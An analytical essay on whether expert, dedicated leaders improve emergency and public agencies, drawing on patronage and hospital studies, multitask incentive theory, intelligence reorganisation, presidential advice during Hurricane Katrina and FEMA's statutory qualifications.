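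While ministers could still appoint by patronage, connected governors were more likely to be promoted to higher-paying colonies. Once there, they granted more tax exemptions, raised less revenue and invested less. In the published version of *The Costs of Patronage*, these differences disappear after patronage appointments were abolished. The damage may have lasted, since Xu (2019), in *The colonial origins of fiscal capacity*, found that countries which had more patronage governors are worse at raising revenue today.

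Governors don't lose expertise when a friend becomes minister, so a lack of expertise can't explain the drop in their performance. Xu attributes the drop to weaker incentives. This is good evidence against rewarding friends with office, but not evidence for appointing experts. It also complicates the case for giving an agency head access to the President. Access based on friendship, as Witt's partly was, may bring an agency resources but make its head harder for the President to discipline.

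Hospitals offer a more direct test of expertise, because there are many hospital heads to compare and failures are easy to count. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *Why the best hospitals are managed by doctors* describes a 2011 study of leading American hospitals, in which those run by doctors had quality scores about 25 percent higher. The article acknowledges that this doesn't prove doctors lead better. Doctors have run the Mayo Clinic and the Cleveland Clinic for about a century, and hospitals this famous can presumably recruit anyone they like.

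*Managers and Public Hospital Performance* (Muñoz and Otero, 2025) has a much better design. In 2003 Chile's Congress replaced discretionary appointments to senior public posts with open competition and higher pay, and public hospitals adopted the new system at different times. Muñoz and Otero compared each adopting hospital with hospitals that had not yet changed. Over the next three years, the reform cut deaths in hospital by about 8 percent, or roughly two per 1,000 patients, from an average of 26 per 1,000. Death rates had not been diverging before the change. Deaths didn't rise at neighboring hospitals or at home, so hospitals weren't turning away sicker patients.

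In 2004, 99 percent of the hospitals' chief executives were doctors. The reform replaced doctors who had no management training with people who did, some of them also doctors. The gains came mostly from hospitals whose new heads had this training, and it made no detectable difference whether those heads were also doctors. Higher pay probably helped attract better candidates, but it doesn't seem to have made anyone work harder, because hospitals that reappointed the same person under the new terms didn't improve. Muñoz and Otero warn that the training may not be the cause of the gains, since better managers may be more likely to study management.

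The result raises the question of what an agency head needs to be an expert in. A surgeon knows what a hospital does but may know little about running one. By the same reasoning, the better choice to lead FEMA would be someone who has managed large emergencies, rather than someone who has only worked in them. Even management experience may not matter everywhere. Muñoz and Otero cite a study of Britain's National Health Service by Janke, Propper and Sadun, who found little evidence that hospital chief executives affected performance.

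### Health officials in the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic produced less evidence on expert leaders than one might hope, even though it was a rare emergency that struck thousands of jurisdictions at once and should have been ideal for comparing them. IZA World of Labor's *Does health professionalism among bureaucrats help weather Covid pandemic* describes a study of the résumés of party secretaries, mayors and their deputies in 294 Chinese cities. Officials counted as having a health background if they had studied or worked in medicine or public health. Cities with such an official at the top had significantly lower infection rates up to the end of February 2020, partly, it seems, because they locked down faster.

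This is about as close as the research comes to testing an expert leader in an unfamiliar catastrophe, and the result favors the expert. But fewer than 15 of the cities, under 5 percent, had such a leader, so a handful of unusual cities could account for the result. The data also cover only the first weeks of the outbreak, when recorded infections depended heavily on how much each city tested.

A related study of national leaders, summarized on the LSE blog (2022), examined governments whose leaders rely more heavily on experts. The researchers argued that a leader's use of science should matter most at the start of a pandemic, when nobody knows what works. After March 2020, governments could copy one another, so the leader's inclinations should have mattered less. If this is right, expertise at the top is most valuable in emergencies for which no plan exists. However, a leader can rely on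 experts without being one, and acting early doesn't necessarily save lives.

There seems to be no comparable research on emergency managers. The United States has fifty state emergency directors and many more local ones. Their careers vary and disasters are frequent, so researchers could compare their performance. Until they do, claims that professional emergency managers handle catastrophes better will rest mainly on case studies like those of FEMA, and on analogies with hospitals and bureaus.

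### The case against experts

Critics of career officials think these officials are bad at politics, while appointees know what elected officials want and can get a program the support it needs. Lewis found a little evidence for this. Chiefs who had worked in the White House, in Congress or in public management elsewhere scored 8.5 to 14.5 points higher on the purpose and design section. But this advantage adds at most about 3 points to a program's total, and it didn't extend to planning, management or results. Gallo and Lewis found that, among agencies whose scores were more trusted, programs whose heads had worked in the White House scored about 8 points lower overall.

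Still, PART is a poor test of political skill. For example, a FEMA director gets no credit in PART scores for being able to persuade the defense secretary to send troops on the first day of a disaster.

Experts may also become insular. Gilmour and Lewis cite Derek Bok, a former president of Harvard, who argues that career systems can encourage secrecy, inertia and elitism, and that regularly bringing in outsiders adds new ideas. The best evidence for this view comes from forecasts of state tax revenue, which can be checked against the actual revenue. According to Lewis, the most accurate forecasts came from mixed agencies, in which either an appointed director led career staff or a career director led staff whom the governor could dismiss. Perhaps the director and the staff each caught errors that the other would have missed. If the same is true of emergencies, the PART studies may overstate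 both the harm done by a generalist who heads an agency full of experts and the good done by an expert who appoints only fellow experts.

The most serious charge against expert heads is that they look after their own profession. Pilny and Roesel (2020), in *Are Doctors Better Health Ministers?*, examined the health ministers of Germany's states from 1955 to 2017, some of whom had been practicing doctors. These ministers decide how many hospitals and beds a state has and how much it invests in them. When a doctor was minister, hospital capacity, investment and insurance funding all rose, and hospitals hired more physicians. The number of patients treated hardly changed, so productivity growth slowed substantially. Hospital doctors tended to become more satisfied with their jobs. Productivity hadn't been on a different path before the doctors took office, which makes it more likely that the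 ministers caused the slowdown.

Pilny and Roesel present this as an exception to earlier research, most of which favors experts. Ministers of finance, education and foreign aid tended to perform better if they had professional experience in the field, though economists who became finance ministers in Swiss cantons also did more creative accounting. The German doctors mostly weren't dedicated heads, since only 10 percent of the health ministries covered health alone. The study therefore shows the effect of expertise among officials who usually had several responsibilities, and can't show whether a minister responsible only for health would have favored doctors more or less.

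It is also unclear how much this counts against having experts run emergency agencies. Beds and staff that treat no additional patients look like waste in an ordinary year, but they could save many lives in a pandemic. An agency head who made a career in emergency management might similarly ask for more response teams and supplies than routine disasters justify. That might be favoritism toward the profession, but FEMA had too few response teams and supplies when Katrina hit.

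## What many duties cost a leader

The PART studies can't show what happens when a leader has ten jobs instead of one. Extra duties could delay decisions, because they all wait for the same person. The leader could also focus on the duties that other people notice and reward, and neglect the rest. These problems need different remedies. For example, a secretary with more deputies would decide faster but might neglect flood planning just as badly.

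### Waiting for the secretary

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple estimate of the delay. Call the number of decisions an official can make in a day the capacity, and the number that arrive in a day the load. The average time between a question's arrival and its answer, in days, is then:

average time = 1 / (capacity − load)

For an official who can make 10 decisions a day, the formula gives these results:

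| Decisions arriving per day | Average time to an answer | Share of that time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 days | 20 percent |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 80 percent |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 95 percent |

Each decision takes a tenth of a day in every row. Going from 8 decisions a day to 9.5 adds less than a fifth to the official's load but quadruples the delay. At 9.5, even an agency that sends the secretary one question a month would wait two days on average, because of everybody else's questions.

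The formula assumes that questions arrive at random at a steady average rate, that some take much longer than others, that one person answers them in order of arrival, and that the load stays below capacity. If every question took the same time, the waiting would be half as long. Real secretaries also delegate, work late and answer easy questions first. The figures are therefore an illustration, not an estimate for DHS, but delay does rise steeply for anyone who is nearly fully occupied. Secretaries also control part of their own load, as Kristi Noem did in 2025 when she required her personal approval for contracts above $100,000.

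One reply, which seems mostly right, is that a leader will deal with emergencies before other work. A secretary who knows that a city is flooding will cancel the day's meetings. If an emergency interrupts all other work, it waits only behind other emergencies. With one emergency decision every ten days, the average time to a decision is 1/(10 − 0.1), or about 0.101 days, however many routine questions are waiting.

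But somebody has to recognize the emergency first. Early reports are often ambiguous, and those that look routine will wait with other routine work. Two days before Katrina's landfall, Secretary Chertoff was still working on other matters. The 9/11 Commission quoted an old remark about Pearl Harbor that surprise can include "responsibility so poorly defined or so ambiguously delegated that action gets lost."

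A dedicated head should recognize an emergency sooner because they have fewer unrelated reports to read. Michael Brown, FEMA's director, recognized the danger of Hurricane Katrina before his superiors did, though it helped little.

### Why some duties get neglected

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents the standard economic theory of neglect. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure.

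In the model, an employer wants a worker to do several tasks, and the worker's cost depends only on total effort. An hour spent on one task therefore makes another hour on any task more burdensome. Let C(t₁ + t₂) be the cost of total effort on two tasks, and let α₁ and α₂ be the rewards for a unit of effort on each. The worker will do both only if

α₁ = α₂ = C′(t₁ + t₂),

where C′ is the cost of a little more effort. If nobody can measure the second task, α₂ is zero, and any positive reward for the first task draws all the effort to it. When the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage and offer no reward for the measured task, even if it can be measured perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a reward, and that up to that point they don't mind how they divide their time.

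Cabinet secretaries don't earn commissions, but they are still rewarded with the President's favor, press coverage and the prospect of a better job. Border arrests and airport lines produce numbers all year, whereas few people ask about a disaster housing plan until there is a disaster. A President could imitate the fixed wage by caring less about the border numbers, but that is unlikely.

The model's other remedy is to put the tasks in separate jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that when many small tasks are divided between two identical workers, each task should belong to only one of them. When the two put in different amounts of effort, one should get the tasks that are hard to measure and the other the tasks that are easy to measure. They also found that an employer should restrict a worker's outside activities most when the main job is hard to measure. Even a valuable activity may be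 worth forbidding, because it would take too much of the worker's time.

Together, these results make a good theoretical case for giving emergency preparedness to someone who is not also responsible for the border. But they depend on the tasks being separable. In the same model, when tasks make each other easier, rewarding one encourages work on both.

*The economics of career concerns, part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) studied government officials, who work partly to build a reputation. Outsiders find it harder to tell an official's talent from luck when the official has several missions rather than one. Effort then does less for the official's reputation, so the official has less reason to work hard. The problem is worse when outsiders don't know which missions an agency is pursuing. On this account, having many duties reduces a leader's total effort as well as distorting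 how the leader divides it.

*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber, 2009) applies the multitask theory to federal agencies and predicts that they will underperform on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with goals that are easier to measure. This can happen without lazy officials or industry influence. It can happen even at an agency that wants exactly what Congress wants, as long as Congress can't be sure of that and judges the agency by the results it can see.

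Biber considers several solutions besides splitting the agency, which often isn't feasible because the goals are too closely connected. Congress can take decisions back, but it delegated them to save time. It can order an agency to find better measures of a neglected goal, though the staff may resist. Or it can let a second agency comment on the first one's decisions or even block them, as the Fish and Wildlife Service can under the Endangered Species Act. A power to block is the most effective of these but brings delay and lawsuits, which would be a serious drawback in an emergency.

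### Agencies with competing duties

In *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan (2012) tested whether regulators do worse when they also have other duties. The question had become urgent after the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, which many people blamed on the Minerals Management Service. This agency regulated offshore drilling, leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of their revenue.

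Carrigan combined the PART results scores of 1,062 programs into scores for 144 agencies. The 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work averaged 47.90 points, compared with 56.94 for the other 106. The gap was about 9.5 points after he controlled for funding and either the agency's political leaning or its department.

This supports the view that competing duties hurt performance, but it fits the theory of neglect poorly. If these agencies had been neglecting regulation in favor of their other work, their regulatory programs should have scored lower than the rest. They averaged 49.00 points on regulation and 48.23 on everything else. However, PART scored agencies on goals that someone had written down and measured, so the most neglected duties may not have appeared in the scores.

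Carrigan also looked for evidence of confusion in federal staff surveys. About 29 percent of employees at the mixed regulators strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with about 32 percent elsewhere. This difference accounted for only part of the gap in scores.

Combining several kinds of work didn't generally harm an agency's performance. Carrigan ran the same test on six other kinds of program, including grants, loans and research. Agencies that combined one of these with other work did significantly worse only when the program provided services directly to the public. In *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, Carrigan (2018) found that agencies with more programs performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or companies. FEMA's disaster relief and the Border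 Patrol's arrests seldom conflict in this way. CISA is closer to the harmful case, since it relies on companies to share information voluntarily, and Congress told it in 2022 to write rules requiring them to report attacks.

The history of the Minerals Management Service also complicates the case for splitting agencies. Carrigan's 2017 book examines it in detail, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center, which he co-directed, published a review. The service's founders deliberately separated revenue collection from regulation because they thought collection had suffered from being too close to it. The separation left the two sides poorly coordinated, and revenue collection suffered most. Safety regulation was more at risk from its close work with the leasing side, but mainly because politicians and the public wanted more drilling. Carrigan describes a cycle in which governments merge agencies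 to improve coordination, split them after a scandal, and later merge them again.

All of this evidence is about agencies rather than individual leaders. The director of a mixed regulator usually has one post, so a secretary with unrelated duties may have a different problem. The best evidence on leaders who held several jobs at once comes from intelligence and defense.

### The Director of Central Intelligence

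The 9/11 Commission concluded that no recent Director of Central Intelligence had effectively done all three parts of the job, which were running the CIA, managing the other intelligence agencies and advising the President, and that management of the other agencies usually suffered. The multitask theory predicts this, because a President notices a bad briefing at once but may never notice a badly managed satellite budget. The director's powers over the other agencies were also weak, but the commission found that directors often hadn't used even the powers they had.

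George Tenet, who held the post at the time, disagreed and told the commission that one person needed both the CIA job and the wider role, according to Government Executive's *CIA director advises caution in overhaul of intelligence bureaucracy* (2004). The CIA job gave him direct access to the President, and the wider role gave him access to the other agencies. He also worried about adding another layer of officials. Tenet was defending his own office, but if he was right, taking away one of a leader's jobs could make the others harder to do.

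Congress agreed with the commission, and in December 2004 it created a Director of National Intelligence to manage the agencies and advise the President, leaving the CIA to a director of its own. The new post still combined two full-time jobs, according to *Leadership and Management*, a chapter of the 2005 report by the presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction. That commission saw a real risk that briefing the President would crowd out management again, and suggested that the director supervise the briefings without attending all of them. It also noted that most of the agencies still belonged to other departments, so the director couldn't simply give them orders.

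Later assessments mostly criticized the director's weak powers. In *John Lehman on Dennis Blair's Resignation as Director of National Intelligence*, Lehman, a member of the 9/11 Commission, complained that the office had grown to over 2,000 people without getting the control over budgets and personnel that the commission had intended. The National Interest's *Unintelligent Design* blamed the office for the failure of three able directors in a few years. According to *There's more to be done* (2011), the political scientists Richard Harknett and James Stever judged the reform "visionary" but found that it had run into barriers.

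Supporters point to better information sharing. Steven Cash, a former CIA and DHS official, said in WYSO's *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (2026) that the agencies had made important but imperfect advances in this area. Critics reply that the office collects no intelligence and adds an unnecessary layer, according to The Cipher Brief's *20 Years Later Assessing the Value of the ODNI*. Tenet had feared much the same.

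The split also created two officials who could come into conflict. *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump* (Drudge Retort, 2026) excerpts an article in which unnamed officials said that the CIA stopped co-authoring assessments with the director's analysts in 2025 amid tension between the two offices. The CIA said it participated fully in the process, and one official said that some co-authoring had resumed.

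Narrowing the job didn't guarantee an expert either. When Tulsi Gabbard resigned as director in June 2026, President Trump made Bill Pulte, who lacked relevant experience, acting director, according to The Daily Beast's *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed*. Jay Clayton took over in August and began restoring the office's coordinating role. By November he was asking some dismissed staff to return, according to Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026).

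The reform is therefore a poor test of giving a leader a single job. It removed one of three jobs, but the agency and budget went with it, and each of the two remaining jobs was full-time. The 9/11 Commission's diagnosis still looks sound, but its remedy needed more statutory authority than Congress was willing to give.

### One commander for the NSA and Cyber Command

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, and Cyber Command conducts the military's operations on computer networks. Since the Pentagon set up the command in 2010, its head has also led the NSA. A spy who has broken into an enemy's network wants to stay there unnoticed, but a commander may want to shut the network down, which would lose the source. A single leader can weigh the intelligence against the attack and decide quickly. Cyber Command also relies on the NSA's experts and equipment.

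In 2017 defense officials told GAO that having one person lead both the NSA and Cyber Command brought faster decisions, closer coordination and more efficient use of resources. They also worried that the two jobs were too much for one person, that the NSA might favor Cyber Command's requests over those of its other customers, and that military operations might expose the agency's tools. A study group under Joseph Dunford, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the arrangement again in 2022 and found substantial benefits in keeping one leader.

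Since 2016 the law has barred the Pentagon from separating the posts of NSA director and Cyber Command chief until its leaders certify that this won't seriously harm Cyber Command. The posts were still joined at the start of 2026, when the Senate was considering Lieutenant General Joshua Rudd for both. President Trump's dismissal of the previous holder, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025 showed a drawback of dual-hatting unrelated to workload, because it left both organizations under an acting head at the same time.

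The case for one commander is fairly strong here because the two jobs use the same people, networks and information, and work on one often helps with the other. A DHS secretary benefits much less from this kind of overlap. Knowing about immigration detention is little help in a hurricane, although commanding the Coast Guard does help.

### Ron Klain and the Ebola response

In October 2014, President Obama appointed Klain, a lawyer and political manager with no medical background, to coordinate the response to Ebola, after a patient died of the disease in Dallas and two of his nurses caught it. Lisa Monaco, the White House homeland security adviser, had been coordinating the response alongside counterterrorism and her other duties, whereas it was Klain's only job. She remained one of his superiors, so he mainly added time and managerial skill.

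During Klain's four months in the job, the government increased the number of hospitals prepared to treat Ebola from a handful to dozens, and Congress approved about $5.4 billion in emergency funding. Nobody else caught the disease in the United States. Klain can plausibly claim some credit for getting the agencies to work together and for helping to win the funding, both tasks for a political manager.

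Klain can't take much credit for ending the outbreak. Cases in Liberia had begun to fall before he started, Obama had already ordered troops to West Africa in September, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had issued stricter rules for protective equipment two days before his first day. Doctors and public health officials continued to make the medical judgments, so the response had the expertise its coordinator lacked. Klain's record suggests that a generalist with one job can coordinate experts who already know what to do, but it provides little evidence about an emergency in which the experts disagree and the coordinator has to decide who is right.

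## Who advises the President in an emergency

Klain could leave the medical judgments to doctors, but only the President can make some decisions in a catastrophe. The Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, lets the President direct every federal agency in a response. Presidents are usually generalists too, so it matters who advises them.

After Katrina, the House select committee concluded in *A Failure of Initiative* that President Bush did not appear to have "received adequate advice and counsel from a senior disaster professional." It reasoned in part that the President could turn to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officer, on military matters but had no regular access to a similar adviser on disasters. The secretary of homeland security officially held that role, but he had many other responsibilities and, by his own testimony, little experience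 with disasters.

The committee inferred the rest of the finding from how Bush behaved. He said afterward that he hadn't expected the levees to breach, although a DHS analysis center had concluded the day before landfall that a storm this strong would probably cause severe flooding, breached levees or both. The committee thought that a president with a good adviser would have known the levees might breach and brought in the Pentagon sooner.

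This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The White House gave the House Katrina Select Committee more than 22,000 pages but, according to a committee supplement, withheld messages between senior staff. Bush had also heard from at least one expert, since the director of the National Hurricane Center warned him about the levees on Sunday's video conference. White House staff were worried enough before landfall to press DHS to convene the interagency group, but Chertoff didn't do so until Tuesday. Tom Davis, the committee's chairman, described the problem differently in public, saying that the White House "failed to act on the massive amounts of information at its disposal," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chertoff Evokes 9/11 in His Katrina Defense*. If Davis was right, Bush had enough information but needed someone to tell him what to do about it.

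### Brown's calls and Chertoff's account

In September 2005 Michael Brown refused to tell the House committee about his conversations with the President. The following February he told the Senate that, as a private citizen, he no longer felt bound to keep quiet. He gave the House committee a sworn deposition the next day.

Brown said that in earlier disasters he had told Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, or Card's deputy Joe Hagin what he needed, and a senior Pentagon official would call to confirm that it was being done. He tried to work the same way during Katrina and avoided Chertoff. He told the Senate that calling the secretary "would have wasted my time." But Card told him to follow the chain of command, and Brown took this to mean that he now had to go through Chertoff or the department's operations center. His access had never had any basis in law, and Card could restrict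 it just by telling him.

It is unclear how much this hindered Brown, because he seems to have asked for little. Under questioning, he said he had made his 30 calls to Card or Hagin to keep the White House informed, not to request specific actions, according to the Los Angeles Times (2006). On Monday night, after Brown had learned that most of New Orleans was under water, Card emailed to ask whether there was anything he should do. Brown replied nine minutes later that housing, transportation and the environment could be long-term issues, but he did not ask for anything. This is hard to reconcile with his testimony that he got things done by requesting them from the White House.

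Chertoff testified that he and his deputy had asked Brown whether he could still run FEMA after the changes Brown had opposed, and had told him he could honorably resign. Brown promised his full commitment. When the storm came, he never advised Chertoff to declare an Incident of National Significance or discussed the plan's catastrophic annex with him. Brown told the House Katrina Select Committee that he would have fought hard against convening the interagency group, which he considered more bureaucracy. He also said he had no reason to think the regular channels would have failed him.

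Brown defended himself by saying that DHS officials had learned of the flooding from a steady flow of calls, emails and video conferences, according to Government Executive's *Ex-FEMA head says White House warned about flooding* (2006). He also complained that Chertoff was absent at first and then telephoned constantly about minor details. He said Chertoff scolded him on Wednesday for visiting Mississippi and ordered him not to leave Baton Rouge. In *Additional Views*, Louisiana Democrats Melancon and Jefferson called this testimony self-serving but took seriously his claim that nobody at the White House had tried to clear the obstacles he reported.

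Both accounts may be largely true. Brown kept his superior out of important decisions, and his superior, once involved, got in his way. The committee's majority blamed Brown for ignoring the national plan but admitted that following it might not have changed the response dramatically.

### Would an expert with direct access have helped?

The argument for putting a disaster expert in direct contact with the President is roughly that presidents act late when no expert warns them, and that the secretary the experts work for passes on only part of what they know. On this view, an expert with direct access would have given the President better advice, which would have led to better decisions and an earlier government response.

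Katrina is only weak evidence that presidents act late because they weren't warned. Bush had warnings, and he declared an emergency unusually early. An expert might still have helped by spelling out what the warnings required. The House committee suggested that if experienced officials had met on the weekend before landfall, they might have planned to evacuate the Superdome and moved buses and boats into position. Planning for this didn't begin until Tuesday evening. But the committee conceded that nobody can know what the group would have done.

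Bush asked no questions on Sunday's conference. Saunders (2017) argues in *No Substitute for Experience* that knowing what to ask depends on a president's own experience, and that seasoned advisers can't make up for a lack of it. The paper compares the Iraq wars of 1991 and 2003, in which many of the same officials served George H. W. Bush and then his son, George W. Bush. The father had been CIA director, ambassador to the United Nations, envoy to China and vice president, while the son had almost no background in foreign policy.

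In October 1990, before the elder Bush heard a plan for attacking Iraqi forces, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney and General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, went through it in detail and judged parts of it unwise. In March 2003, the younger Bush asked General Tommy Franks what would happen after the invasion. Franks answered that there would be "lord mayors" in the major cities and towns, and Bush hardly followed up. Saunders argues that the two cases differ because advisers check their work more carefully when they expect a knowledgeable president to check it too. An inexperienced president is also more likely to sideline dissenters and to get proposals that look more certain than they are.

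Two wars are too few to establish Saunders's claim, especially with the September 11 attacks in between. But if Saunders is right, an expert adviser only partly makes up for a president's inexperience. A FEMA head who tells an inexperienced president that a storm looks very bad also has to say which decision the President must make, and by when.

Testing whether secretaries filter out what their experts know is harder, because nobody records what doesn't reach the President. The closest evidence comes from 61 occasions between the Eisenhower and Carter administrations when presidents considered using force. The records contain 5,404 statements by 176 people, all from memos to the President or meetings he attended. Researchers used a computer program to sort the text into military subjects and political ones, such as support at home or an enemy's resolve, and a word list to measure how much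 uncertainty each department expressed.

State Department officials were about 60 percent more likely than others to concentrate on political subjects, and they used about 12 percent more words expressing uncertainty. The 60 percent difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant in comparisons within the same crisis, but a difference remained on a finer measure of subject matter. The departments differed much less on what to do. Pentagon civilians were more aggressive in 30 percent of cases and State Department officials in 25 percent, with no real difference in nearly half.

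So a president who leaves out a department may still hear as many arguments for or against force, but lose a particular kind of knowledge, including what is uncertain. Something similar could happen when a DHS secretary speaks for FEMA, as Chertoff's failure to ask about the supply system suggests. But the records cover only what presidents heard or read, often from the secretaries themselves, so they can't show how much the secretaries left out.

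During Katrina, the White House was a bottleneck as well as the secretary. In PBS's *Former FEMA Chief Questioned by Congress*, Brown says he called Hagin at least twice on Monday to explain what was going on, but the White House waited for a DHS situation report the next morning before treating the levee breach as confirmed. A direct line to the White House doesn't help much if staff there wait for someone else to confirm what they hear.

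Access also seems to work best when agencies share information with one another. Jost's *Leaders, Bureaucracy, and Miscalculation in International Crisis* uses a dataset of national security institutions around the world from 1946 to 2015 and finds that states that brought officials into the leader's decision-making tended to do better in international crises. In *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises*, Jost (2023) argues that this is because the leader hears what the agencies know, and because the agencies do better work when they have to argue with one another. But leaders choose these institutions, so the ones who welcome advice may also handle crises better for other reasons.

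Transcripts of 2,685 American foreign policy meetings between 1947 and 1988 provide better evidence that advice changes decisions. Political scientists used participants' biographies to estimate how hawkish each one was, then recorded what the meetings decided. Of 950 decisions about adversaries, 702 were hostile and 248 cooperative. With advisers weighted by how much they spoke, a meeting with the most hawkish set was expected to produce more than three times as many hostile decisions as one with the least hawkish set. The President's own hawkishness made no consistent difference, but with only eight presidents, the study could easily have missed an effect.

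The result doesn't seem to come from presidents choosing advisers who already agree with them. Hawkishness varied at least five times as much within administrations as between them, and the pattern held when the researchers compared meetings under the same president. They also found that hawkish advisers swayed experienced presidents about as much as inexperienced ones. This counts against Saunders's argument but doesn't refute it, because the test measured how far advisers pushed presidents toward conflict, not how carefully anyone had checked the plans.

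All this shows that advisers have influence, but not that experts use it well, since a hawk and a dove can be equally expert and still disagree about whether to attack. Advisers' influence also comes not only from the quality of their advice. *The Role of Advisors*, by Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, points out that they also control agendas and apply political pressure.

Nearly all of this research is about war and diplomacy, which differ from disasters in important ways. A foreign government may hide its plans, while hurricane forecasts are public. Almost nobody argues against rescuing people, so in a disaster the President mainly has to decide how much help to send and how early. The findings about hawks and doves therefore apply poorly to disasters. Saunders's argument about questions probably applies well, because a president who doesn't know that it takes days to assemble hundreds of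 buses won't ask about them in time. The research is probably most useful for emergencies in which the basic facts are in doubt, such as a new disease or an attack by an unknown enemy.

### One adviser or a debate

The political scientist Alexander George thought presidents needed several advisers who disagreed. Under his system, called multiple advocacy, the President listens to a structured debate among people with different views, none of whom has a large advantage over the others. George expected this to help people search for information and weigh it better.

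Sunday's video conference on Katrina included many of the right people, among them FEMA's head, the hurricane center and the states, but the participants hardly debated. Brown asked Jeff Smith, a Louisiana emergency official, whether the state had any unmet needs, and Smith said no. Smith later said that the "single biggest failure" of the federal response was not recognizing what the storm was likely to do. If someone on the call had been responsible for arguing that the preparations were too small, Smith might have answered differently.

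Saunders doubts that the balance George wanted is realistic. Powell, by 2003 the secretary of state, had the stature to argue against invading Iraq. But that stature also threatened an inexperienced president, and the administration had sidelined him almost from the start. Experiments are also discouraging. In tests for biases that favor conflict, groups were as biased as individuals, and diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones. Jost's results, which suggest that competition between agencies improves what leaders hear, are more favorable to George.

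Debate also takes time. There was enough of it two days before Katrina's landfall, but there would be much less after an earthquake.

### The chairman of the Joint Chiefs

The House committee's model for a disaster adviser came from a reform that followed military failures. In April 1980 the United States tried and failed to rescue its hostages in Iran, and critics blamed the services' inability to work together. General David Jones, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, publicly called for reform in 1982, over the objections of several service chiefs. The 1983 bombing of the Marine barracks in Beirut and communication failures during the invasion of Grenada the same year strengthened the case. Congress enacted the reform in the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986.

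The act made the chairman the President's principal military adviser. It also gave the chairman a deputy and responsibility for the Joint Staff, according to a U.S. Senate hearing record. The heads of the services lost much of their direct contact with the President, and the act took them out of the chain of command. Since then, orders have gone from the President through the defense secretary to the commanders responsible for each region or type of operation.

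Assessments of the act are mixed. In the decade after it passed, supporters credited it with the victory over Iraq in 1991. Eliason (2026), in *Executive Summary*, calls it easily the most important military reform of modern times but says people still argue about whether it succeeded. When Congress reviewed the act in 2016, most observers agreed that a review was due but disagreed on what to change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Goldwater-Nichols at 30*.

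Very little of this debate is about whether presidents now get better advice, and *Grading Goldwater-Nichols at Forty Years; Has it Worked?* (Wills, 2024) concludes that nobody can tell. Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary at the time of the reform, had said that the advice he was already getting from the Joint Chiefs was uniformly good, and outsiders struggle to distinguish bad advice from unpopular advice. Wills is not neutral, since he is a naval specialist who wants the services to have more independence, but he seems right about this. He also thinks that the changes to operational command worked and should stay. Because this support comes from a critic, the clearer chain of command looks like the best-supported part of the reform, but the House committee wanted to copy the advisory part.

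### Objections to a direct line

Direct access to the President can split the chain of command. Senator Robert Bennett said that if he were Homeland Security Secretary Michael Chertoff, he would find it "very disturbing" to have a subordinate who preferred to call the White House. The risk is greater at FEMA than in the military because FEMA's head both advises the President and runs operations, while the chairman of the Joint Chiefs advises the President but doesn't command troops. A president used to hearing from FEMA's head may start giving orders on the same call, leaving the secretary responsible for an operation that someone else is running.

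One solution is for the adviser to tell the President and the secretary the same thing at the same time. Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he owed both of them a full range of options and a rigorous assessment of the risks. But serving two superiors can cause confusion. According to War on the Rocks, the Goldwater-Nichols Act arguably blurred the line between the chairman's role and the defense secretary's.

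A principal adviser can also keep the President from hearing other advisers. Wills complains that favoring the chairman's advice limits the President's access to the views of the other chiefs. It is much safer to make an expert the President's main source than the only one. If Brown had been the only person allowed to brief Bush on Katrina, Bush would have depended on him to pass on the hurricane center's warning about the levees.

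A president can also ignore an adviser, whatever the law says. In October 1990 Powell was the principal military adviser and wanted to contain Saddam Hussein instead of attacking. He wasn't usually invited to the private meeting where the President could hear this case, but Cheney, his superior, suggested that he bring it there. In this instance the secretary, who supposedly blocks an adviser's access to the President, helped provide it. Tallo, who studied how leaders deal with their bureaucracies, argues that leaders who distrust officials tend to exclude them or replace them with loyalists. A new title for FEMA's head would probably do little to change such a president's mind.

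Presidents may have a good political reason to keep experts at a distance. Jost argues in *Bureaucracies at War* that the institutions that give leaders the best information also let officials punish those leaders, so many do without such institutions. An expert who has warned the President in person can later tell Congress about the warning, as Brown did five months after he resigned.

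## What the law can require of an agency head

Congress can decide who is eligible to run an agency, whom that person answers to and what a superior may take away from the agency, although it can't make a president listen to an expert. After Katrina, it set all three kinds of rules for FEMA. Until then, according to the Congressional Research Service, the laws that created FEMA's top posts had set no qualifications for them, so Michael Brown's inexperience, even if it was a scandal, didn't break any such rule.

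### The Post-Katrina Act, clause by clause

President Bush signed the Post-Katrina Act on October 4, 2006. The Act requires the President to choose FEMA's head, now called the administrator, from people with "a demonstrated ability in and knowledge of emergency management and homeland security." They must also have at least five years of executive leadership and management experience in the public or private sector (OpenJurist, *6 USC 313*).

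The five years of management experience that the law requires can be in any field, including running a supermarket chain. People often misread this requirement. Government Executive's *Bush, lawmakers at odds over qualifications for FEMA chief* (2006), for example, described it as five years of related experience. Only the knowledge requirement concerns expertise, and Congress didn't specify a number of years, a degree or a previous post for it.

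This wording would do little to separate good heads from bad ones. By August 2005, a friendly Senate could have found even Brown qualified by counting his years at FEMA and at the horse association. James Lee Witt had run Arkansas's emergency office for four years, which would have left him a year short unless the Senate counted management work elsewhere.

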